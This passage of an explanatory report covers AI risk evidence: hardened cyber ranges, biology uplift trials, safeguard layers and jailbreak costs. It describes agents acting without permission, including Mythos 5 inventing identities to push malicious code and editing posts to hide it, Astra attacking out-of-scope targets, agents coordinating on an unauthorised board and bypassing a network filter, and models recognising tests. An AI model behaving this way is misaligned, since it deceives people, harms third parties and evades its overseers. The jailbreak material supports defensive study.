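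UK AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with no planted route for an attacker. It expected no model released in 2026 to break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1, UK AISI announced that two models had broken in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a successful attack as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, behavior UK AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

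This is strong evidence of ability, with several qualifications. UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no security staff, and it lacked the latest software updates and one of Windows' main defences. A set-up mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than UK AISI had intended. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the institute's explanation that the models in effect began from "a position of assumed compromise", though without login details. The result is therefore better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they can get into one.

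### Agents that left the test

In these simulations, the models attacked what their testers had told them to attack. In July 2026, some attacked real people instead.

UK AISI was running a hacking exercise with seven models and had left them connected to the internet so they could download tools. On July 28, its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff then discovered that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

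In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also left instructions that other agents working on the same exercise found and used. A human reviewer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

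Mythos 5 acted this way in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That rate would be alarming in ordinary use, but UK AISI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the model to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. OpenAI says the instructions did name the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but UK AISI admits it had not specifically told them to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet. These mistakes don't fully explain the behavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. UK AISI could not tell how far the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

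UK AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. It said it was partly to blame because it had not reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, UK AISI tested for similar behaviour in a simulation, with the model's cyber classifiers off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the scope of its task, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. When UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked other systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

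Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval even after reasoning that nobody had read the question. Astra may also have noticed the environment was simulated and behaved differently as a result. UK AISI said only that it was "possible" the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

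These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, which says Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, as OpenAI's decoy tests had suggested. Both sets of results may be accurate, because a model can learn to leave a neighbouring server alone and still fail to recognise a limit in a different situation. Completing a supply-chain attack also takes skill, so part of Astra's higher rate may come from greater ability. But UK AISI found that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned activities more often, so ability is unlikely to be the whole explanation. OpenAI's claim now seems true of its own tests but not of the model in general.

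### No verdict on a deployed model

None of these publications calls a deployed model acceptable, unacceptable or fit for withdrawal. The institutes measure what a model can do, what it does when nobody stops it and how easily someone can bypass its safeguards. They sometimes also recommend precautions. After the Astra test, for example, UK AISI said that sandboxing and monitoring might be necessary in addition to OpenAI's standard safeguards.

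The Zero Energy result is the best test of this pattern, because the finding was striking and the model was already in use. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had been on general release for two weeks when UK AISI published the result. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations that might be attacked to fix security flaws within hours and to take old systems offline if they could not protect them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. It also warned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. OpenAI replied that UK AISI had tested a pre-launch version and that the public one had stricter safeguards.

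Independent experts write the International AI Safety Report for governments. TechRepublic's *U.K.'s International AI Safety Report Highlights Rapid AI Progress* described the 2025 edition as 96 experts' summary of existing research, meant to support government decisions. The 2026 edition notes that several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. It similarly does not judge whether the developers were right to release them.

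Officials may say more in private than in public. UK AISI shared the Zero Energy findings with the prime minister before publication, and it works with companies on their safeguards before launch. Its public silence on whether a model should be in use is not evidence that it approves.

### Should the institutes judge?

Institutes have good reasons to stop at measurement. Whether a model is acceptable depends on how many people would misuse it, how well their targets can defend themselves, what rival models offer and how much good the model does. A hacking simulation measures none of these. Weighing thousands of useful software repairs against a small chance of disaster is also a political choice, and testers, unlike ministers, cannot be voted out.

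Certifying a model could also do harm. Companies would advertise the certificate and customers would trust it, but a new jailbreak or an update to the model could invalidate it within days. The two versions of Mythos Preview, for example, were only weeks apart. The institutes also depend on voluntary access, and a company that expected public condemnation might stop giving them early access to its models.

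Someone still has to decide whether a model is safe, and when the institutes decline, the developer usually decides alone. Developers can also benefit from the testing without having passed anything. OpenAI's system card for o1 mentioned that the two institutes had tested the model but left out the results. A reader could easily take the mention as reassurance, although the institutes had expressly refused to give any.

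When the institutes give no verdict, other people judge with less information. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio risks and broken guardrails*, for example, said the tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet revealed "significant shortcomings" and raised alarming questions about the state of AI safety. That reading of the safeguard results is defensible, but an advocacy group cannot see the biology findings that UK AISI withheld. Outsiders also get some results late. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release but published the supply-chain results on September 28, more than three weeks after the rollout began.

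Government institutes have good reason not to judge whether a model's benefits justify its risks, but much less reason to withhold judgment on whether a model has crossed its developer's own threshold. UK AISI says it compares models with developers' thresholds, but it left those comparisons out of the chemistry and biology results in the Trends Report. Publishing them would require it to judge only whether the developer had put the model in the right category, not what society should tolerate. An independent judgment would have been especially useful for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI still rates High in biology only as a precaution.

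## How strong is the evidence that deployed models add to the danger?

OpenAI still calls Astra's biology rating a precaution, partly because good answers to written questions don't show how much a model would help someone at a laboratory bench. The direct test is to compare beginners who use a model in a real laboratory with beginners who don't. Only one large trial of this kind appears to have been published, and it used models from the summer of 2025.

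### The laboratory trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, without their safety classifiers.

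Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, so participants had to find a method themselves and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

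The researchers decided in advance that their main measure would be the number of people who completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people with access to models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%).

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the group with models, 68.8% of people grew the cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates falls just short of statistical significance. The model group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked.

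Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues pooled the results in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that access to models makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is the most likely reading, but the interval also includes effects ranging from cutting people's chances by about a quarter to more than doubling them.

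The trial was independent of any one developer but not of the industry, because the Frontier Model Forum was one of its funders and had a representative on the advisory board. The Forum had no authority over the design.

### What the trial can rule out

The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish, but far fewer did, which left hardly any successes to compare. They calculate that a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of finishing only about 36% of the time, and a tripling about 73% of the time.

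The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. At the top of that range, models would raise beginners' success rate from 6.6% to about 17%. The trial does not exclude an increase of that size, which would matter a great deal if the skill were making a weapon, but a fivefold increase is well outside the range.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, but it is poor evidence that they gave no help.

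The trial was easier than a real attack in that the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the DNA work and let people do the steps as separate tasks. It was harder in that participants could not study between sessions or ask anyone for advice. Also, 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph, although the models could have used pictures to diagnose failed experiments. A determined attacker might get more out of the same models. However, heavier users were no more successful at growing cells, so more time with a chatbot was not enough by itself. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

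The trial also provides no evidence about people who already have laboratory skills. The outside experts who tested ChatGPT agent thought such users would gain the most. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers argues that studies of expert teams are essential but will be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands

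Some biologists took the result as confirmation that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. If they are right, better models may not help beginners much. But the 2025 models may just have given bad advice, which developers can fix.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out. Their paper, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, was a joint project of SecureBio and the research institute RAND, published in November 2026. It focuses on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right fragments on a computer before assembling them by hand.

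The original trial may have understated the model group's hands-on skill. It counted 56 people in that group as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them made the right product. The notebooks show that many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used the right fragments with the right method in their last attempt. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the manual work was 41%, almost twice the 21% that the original count implied.

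The models were responsible for many of the wrong choices. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, told the Hindustan Times in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The higher figure is still an upper estimate of what better advice could have achieved, since people who chose badly might also have been worse at lab work.

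Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope much better with badly worded questions. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. This prediction is reasonable, and it makes the 2025 result a weaker defense of a model released in 2026. But they compared the quality of the models' advice, and a beginner with better advice could still fail for other reasons.

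Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of beginners using 2026 models. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a set of 100 tasks in November 2026 to test how well models interpret raw experimental data. The tasks involve ambiguous images and failed experiments, which are close to the problems that stopped the beginners, but they test models without a person doing the lab work. In an earlier project with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio, OpenAI had GPT-5 use several rounds of real experiments to improve a standard method for copying DNA. This is evidence that a model can contribute to practical science, but it doesn't show that a beginner could use the model to do the same.

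The gap exists partly because new models come out faster than trials can be completed. Four leading models were released while Hong and colleagues were running their trial. According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR proposes running such trials every six months, with cheaper tests in between. The cost is small for the companies concerned, and METR identifies the main obstacle as a shortage of people who can organise such studies.

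### Much larger gains on a computer

Beginners gain far more from models when the whole task can be done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026) gave people without biological training eight sets of difficult questions and computer tasks, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants had only the internet, while others could also use a range of models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

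After adjustment for differences between people and questions, beginners' accuracy was about 5% without models and over 17% with them, or about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a 4.16-fold improvement, but that figure is an odds ratio (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Beginners with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison.

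Unlike participants in the laboratory trial, these participants used the models with ordinary safeguards, so the study comes closer to testing the products the public could use. About 90% of participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards.

The study's results on written and multiple-choice questions come from only ten people, although each answered many questions. Another 47 people did the computing tasks. On one of these, a long exercise in designing a virology experiment, models gave no advantage. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. If so, much of a model's value on such a task lies in finding the right source, which fits SecureBio's finding that ChatGPT agent's clearest gain was in searching the literature.

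As described earlier, UK AISI found that beginners with a model were much more likely to write a feasible protocol, and participants in Anthropic's planning trial produced better plans with Claude. These gains seem recent. Anthropic notes that a similar planning experiment in 2023 found no significant difference between people with models and people with only the internet.

Models have also become better at answering such questions on their own. Hindustan Times reported in May 2026 that experts had averaged 22% on a virology troubleshooting test and beginners using models had averaged 28%, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% alone. Beginners apparently failed to use much of the models' ability, either because they asked poor questions or because they overruled good answers.

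A review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. Another of Zhang and colleagues' results helps explain why. When participants with models said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time. A confident mistake can do more harm in a laboratory than on a quiz, because a beginner may lose weeks before the experiment fails, and may not know which step went wrong.

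### From laboratory skill to an attack

Even a beginner who succeeds at all these tasks is a long way from causing an outbreak. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the institute's research on AI and biotechnology, calls getting information from a model one small step on a long path. The attacker must still obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Guerra also says that the risk of the whole process is very hard to test, so researchers have to rely on snapshots of single steps.

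Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the result of the laboratory trial. Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and the rest were specialists in biosecurity or virology. The median forecast was that 27% of the model group would finish the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. The virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40%.

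The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3% before they learned the trial's result and 0.2% afterwards. When asked to imagine a 2026 trial in which 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without, they put the chance at 0.7%.

These estimates are opinions about a rare event from people who had just been badly wrong about a simpler question, but they help show the scale of the problem. For an outbreak that would kill 100,000 people, the difference between an annual probability of 0.3% and one of 0.7% is 400 expected deaths a year. A laboratory result that most people would consider modest could therefore justify expensive precautions.

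The forecasters did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of the model group would succeed in a 2026 repeat. But they made it before Rodriguez and colleagues reported how much of the failure was due to bad advice.

### Criminals and spies

The evidence is more direct in cybersecurity, because an attacker with a good model needs no laboratory work and investigators can sometimes examine what the model did.

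In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The attackers got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, including exploring networks, finding weaknesses and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and made a handful of important decisions in each attack. The attackers got Claude to help by presenting the work as legitimate security testing.

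Claude also sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work, or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025, banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations.

The estimate of 80 to 90% comes from Anthropic, and outsiders can't check it. It also measures Claude's share of the work, which can be larger than its share of the harm. A state intelligence service can hire skilled hackers, so without Claude it might have attacked the same targets more slowly or attacked fewer of them. In that case, Claude would still have increased the danger, but its share of the work would overstate the increase.

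AI may help less skilled attackers much more. In February 2026, Amazon's security researchers reported that a Russian-speaking criminal or small group had used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The attacker relied on weak passwords and poorly protected systems, and moved on when a network was well defended. The researchers thought that the attacker had limited technical ability and that AI had made attacks on this scale possible.

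These two cases are the best evidence that deployed models add to the danger, because the attackers used models that were publicly available. Neither case came close to the scale of harm that OpenAI's thresholds are meant for. But companies can report only the misuse they detect, so the known cases are probably a small part of the total. The two cases also predate GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical.

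### When models acted without permission

The most dramatic incidents of 2026 involved no criminal or spy. OpenAI was running a cyber evaluation between July 11 and 13 when the agents, which it believed were isolated from one another and from the outside world, broke into Hugging Face. METR's August report on the incident found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main purpose was to learn how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

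On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency reported that the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that the earliest cases dated from April. Malicious software that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, according to Reuters.

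OpenAI had further incidents. On September 20 an agent in a training run bypassed a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported, and OpenAI stopped the run. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer, and that OpenAI paused training of its latest models hours after disclosing the probing.

| Case | Models | Where they were running | Did a person intend harm? |
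|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, reported November 2025 | Claude | Public service | Yes |
| Firewall break-ins, early 2026 | Several commercial AI services | Public service | Yes |
| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | OpenAI agents | Cyber evaluation | No |
| Three breached organisations, disclosed July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model | Faulty evaluations | No |
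| Contact with an outside chatbot, September 2026 | An OpenAI agent | Training | No |

Withdrawing a model from customers would not have prevented the incidents in the last three rows, because they all happened while the companies were testing or training their own models. Mythos 5 also acted without permission in UK AISI's tests on the live internet. The obvious remedy is to make tests and training safer.

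The incidents still matter for customers because companies often sell the same underlying model they test. Mythos 5, for example, went to selected partners in June 2026. Customers also give models access to tools and leave them to work for hours. The test conditions were unusual because cyber evaluations give models hacking tasks and often run without the usual filters. But a model that ignores one boundary to complete a task could ignore another in a customer's network. The evidence so far shows that models can ignore boundaries under test conditions, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

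### Why the tests can mislead in either direction

The tests can understate a model's danger, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model than its testers did. They can also overstate it. A high score on written questions suggests that a beginner could do the work with the model's help, but the laboratory trial found little sign of this.

The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all recognise tests more often than earlier ones, which makes their good behaviour in tests less reassuring. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

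A model that knows it is being tested can also look worse than it is. If it believes it is in a game with no real victims, it may attack more freely than it would in a customer's system. UK AISI could not tell how far this explained its agents' actions. The possibility that a model knew about the test is therefore a reason for caution about bad results as well as good ones.

Developers also evaluate their own models, and they have an obvious interest in finding them safe enough to sell. Sceptics sometimes suspect that companies instead exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful. The best remedy for either bias is evidence from people who have no product to sell. In biology, that evidence shows a large effect in tests done on computers but a small or uncertain one in the laboratory.

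People who find the warnings alarmist can point to the second result. Peppin and colleagues argued in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) that much of the research was speculative and that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that making a deadly virus takes much more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping it works. Knowing why one experiment failed and how to fix the next is a skill people can't learn from textbooks alone. The laboratory trial supports this view for beginners in 2025. That support is weaker in late 2026, because Rodriguez and colleagues have shown that the models' mistakes accounted for part of the failure, and newer models make fewer mistakes.

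Zhang and colleagues think developers have been complacent. They argue that governments and developers should either demonstrate that deployed models do not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier, or add much stronger safeguards before giving the public access. Their results show that more people can now get expert answers to hard biological questions, but the study included no laboratory work, so it does not show that more people could make a weapon. Proving that models are safe would also be very hard. A trial could show that any effect is probably small, but even one with 153 people in a laboratory for eight weeks could not rule out a doubling.

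The METR post takes a position between these two. It interprets the trial as a sign that the current risk is lower than most experts had thought, but argues that benchmarks alone can no longer rule out the danger, now that models beat experts on most of them. The post therefore recommends that companies build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. It also argues that a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can tighten the safeguards later. That reasoning applies to closed models such as Claude and GPT, but not to any release that the developer cannot reverse.

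## Do the safeguards work well enough for restriction to be the answer?

A developer that can show its model is too weak to help with a weapon can release it without special safeguards. Anthropic made that argument for Claude Sonnet 3.7 but could not make it for Claude Opus 5.5, which had reached CB-1. OpenAI could not make it for GPT-6 Astra either, because it rated that model Critical in cybersecurity. Both models are in public use because their developers believe the safeguards prevent users from accessing the most dangerous abilities. If the developers are wrong, anyone with an account can use those abilities, and the case for restriction fails.

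There is no agreed standard for how good the safeguards must be. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said it could not reliably quantify the risk of catastrophe, so it interpreted its own standard as requiring "significant obstacles" in the most likely paths to harm. OpenAI made a stronger claim for ChatGPT agent, that with the safeguards in place users "cannot cause severe harm" by the routes in its threat model. But it also accepted that someone might find a universal jailbreak after launch, so Anthropic's more modest claim is easier to defend.

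### What each layer is meant to stop

| Layer | What it is meant to stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Open requests for dangerous help | Well-known jailbreaks get past it in most models |
| Classifiers | Dangerous exchanges that get past the refusals | They must decide quickly, and they block some harmless work |
| Monitoring and bans | Misuse that continues over weeks | They often act after the user has the answer |
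| Vetted access | Use of the less restricted version by strangers | A customer may be dishonest or lose its login details |
| Security of the weights | Theft of the model itself | The most capable attackers may still succeed |

Developers added classifiers because refusal training alone was too easy to bypass. Anthropic divided uses of the model into prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable, generated artificial examples of each, and trained language models to tell them apart. Its slower monitoring systems can be more accurate because users don't have to wait for them to finish, but they can't block an answer that a user has already read.

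Monitoring does find offenders. Anthropic studied a subset of its bans, 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. That number doesn't measure how many offenders Anthropic missed, or what the banned users had learned before they were banned. OpenAI tested its process by sending two days of its red-teamers' conversations to its reviewers, who banned every active tester. A real attacker could be more discreet, or spread the work over several accounts.

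For vetted access, Anthropic checks that an organisation is legitimate, has basic security and has followed Anthropic's rules. It continues to monitor these customers and can turn the classifiers back on.

Anthropic designed the security part of ASL-3 to resist activists, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and broad, untargeted campaigns by states. It did not design it to resist states that target the company specifically, or about ten other groups with the resources of a state. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4 would not add much to what such attackers could already do. That is plausible if they keep the stolen model to themselves, but less so if they sell or leak it.

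The standard also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defined as people who have continuing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. These are the employees best placed to copy the model, though Anthropic's two-person rule makes theft harder even for them.

### How much the layers block

Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic applied known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions, producing about 10,000 test prompts. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. They also blocked 98.3% of successful attacks that outside testers had made against an earlier version. That version stopped 93.1%.

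These block rates are high, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently had a 0.3% chance of success, someone who made about 230 attempts would have a 50% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, hundreds of blocked requests should attract attention, and one answer would still leave someone far from having a weapon. Even so, a block rate measures how often a fixed set of attacks fails, not how likely a persistent attacker is to fail.

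OpenAI published separate figures for each layer of ChatGPT agent's safeguards. On difficult prompts from biosecurity experts, refusal training alone produced a safe answer 87.9% of the time, compared with 77.9% for the earlier model o4-mini. The fast classifier recognised 96% of conversations about biology. The slower reasoning model then caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a test that included jailbreaks its previous version had missed.

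If these layers failed independently, a little over 2% of the experts' difficult prompts would get through all of them. The real figure could be lower, because the reasoning model's test was unusually hard, but it could also be much higher, because an attacker looks for a method that defeats every layer at once. FAR.AI, an outside testing group, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT agent and found three weaknesses that let an attacker get past some layers but not all. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and use of tools, so a failure there could undermine the other safeguards.

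Strict filters also block legitimate work. About 35% of what OpenAI's reasoning model flagged in its test was harmless. Red-teamers sent OpenAI 179 examples of the agent's behaviour, 25 of which were unnecessary refusals. OpenAI accepted such mistakes because it preferred to catch more of the dangerous exchanges. Sending blocked questions to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, reduces the disruption to legitimate work but doesn't eliminate it.

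### How long it takes to break them

By December 2025, UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, though some had become much harder to break. It compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. Using a publicly known weakness, an expert broke the older one in ten minutes. The newer one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. UK AISI expected a novice to need far longer.

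Anthropic had found something similar in a public challenge with an early set of classifiers for chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions, only four got past them on all eight. Those four spent about 50 hours on average, and none spent less than an estimated 33. But Anthropic used smaller classifiers in the product and tuned them to block fewer harmless requests, so it warned that the product might be easier to break.

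Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about how useful a jailbroken model is. In Anthropic's challenge, the successful answers were less detailed than an unprotected model's on seven of the eight questions. Anthropic takes this as evidence that a jailbreak often damages the model's answers, and a separate internal study of one jailbreak supports that conclusion. UK AISI's jailbreaks produced answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Anthropic's participants could move on as soon as an answer passed, which probably explains part of the difference. UK AISI's result is therefore the safer estimate of what a skilled attacker could get.

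The improvement is also uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's work, Davies (2025) reported that safeguards against biological misuse took about five hours to break, compared with ten minutes for those against other harmful requests. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. UK AISI found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, which depended mostly on how much work the developer had put into it.

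Safeguards against cyber misuse were weaker. The Decoder reported that UK AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking the final version. In February 2026, UK AISI reported that even the best-defended systems could be bypassed.

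FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) is the most direct comparison between companies. Testers ran the same automated attacks against four models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, and estimated how much an attacker with their tools would spend to find one.

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
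|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all fields tested; $24 for cybersecurity alone |

The result for Fable 5 and Sol is consistent with UK AISI's finding that every system can be broken, because FAR.AI simulated an attacker who makes little effort, while UK AISI uses experts who work on one system for hours. A cost of $14,000 would deter a casual attacker but not a well-funded criminal group. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, and it does not treat a good result as proof of security.

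Google had concluded that Gemini 3.1 Pro was below its critical level for cyberattacks, so its case for releasing the model depended less on safeguards than OpenAI's case for Astra did. Even so, an attacker whom Fable refuses can try Gemini or Grok next. FAR.AI says every weakness it found has a known defence that another developer already uses. The weak safeguards on Gemini and Grok are therefore good evidence that some companies have not tried hard enough, but they don't show that restriction can't work.

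The best safeguards are a serious obstacle for a beginner seeking help with a biological weapon, but they are weaker against a skilled attacker. A company also cannot use the results for Fable or Sol to defend a model whose safeguards can be broken for $58.

### Repairs and the patient attacker

Since some jailbreaks will succeed, restriction also depends on finding and fixing them quickly. Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. For 50 hours of work, the top reward is $520 an hour, which gives many skilled people a reason to report a jailbreak instead of selling it. While preparing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI gave UK AISI access to its policy text and its monitors' reasoning. UK AISI found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing, and OpenAI fixed them all.

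Anthropic repairs its classifiers by having a language model generate many variations of a reported attack and training the classifiers on them. In one experiment, this reduced the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Training took less than an hour and evaluation an hour or two, although deploying the new classifier could take days. The repair also raised the share of questions wrongly blocked on an advanced biology test from 17.9% to 21.5%.

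Anthropic made the same tradeoff in June 2026, when it introduced a new classifier after a disputed bypass of Fable 5. The classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flagged more harmless coding requests, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

For Opus 4, Anthropic expected that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Over an eight-week project, that could still mean six to eleven days with a working jailbreak. Anthropic thought these gaps in protection were tolerable because an attacker would need repeated help, and laboratory problems can arise on days when no such jailbreak is available.

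This argument is reasonable for laboratory work but weaker for planning. Anthropic admitted that someone might get a useful plan quickly and carry it out without further help. In its planning trial, two days with Opus 4 made a large difference. A short gap in the safeguards could therefore matter more than Anthropic's main threat model suggests.

Ordinary mistakes can also leave gaps that tests of a classifier's resistance to attack won't detect, such as a classifier that nobody has turned on. Anthropic expected classifier failures to be rare, but considered them worse than a public jailbreak because a user needs no skill to exploit them. Yet the eleven-month gap in its filtering of contractor chats began the same month it published this assessment.

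### Which jailbreaks matter

The term "jailbreak" covers failures ranging from trivial ones to a failure of the whole system. Anthropic sets its cyber classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which creates a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer a request within that margin, where the answer is probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak enables a particular dangerous behaviour, such as one kind of attack, and a universal jailbreak enables a whole class of dangerous behaviours.

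In June 2026 Anthropic proposed four criteria for judging how serious a cyber jailbreak is. It was developing them with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker AI models, already allow.
- Breadth: how many different offensive tasks it works for.
- Ease of weaponization: how little skill and effort someone needs to turn it into an attack.
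- Discoverability: how easily someone else could find or obtain it.

Anthropic later published an early draft of the full framework, along with a list of what Fable 5's classifiers are and are not meant to prevent. The draft has five levels, from CJS-0 (informative) to CJS-4 (critical), according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards*.

Suppose a student finds an odd wording that makes a restricted model write a working attack on one discontinued office printer. She posts it on a public forum, and it works for everyone on the first try, so ease and discoverability are high. But attacks on this printer have been online for years, weaker models can write them too, and the wording fails for any other target, so capability gain and breadth are low. This is a narrow harmful jailbreak, and the developer should fix it without much alarm.

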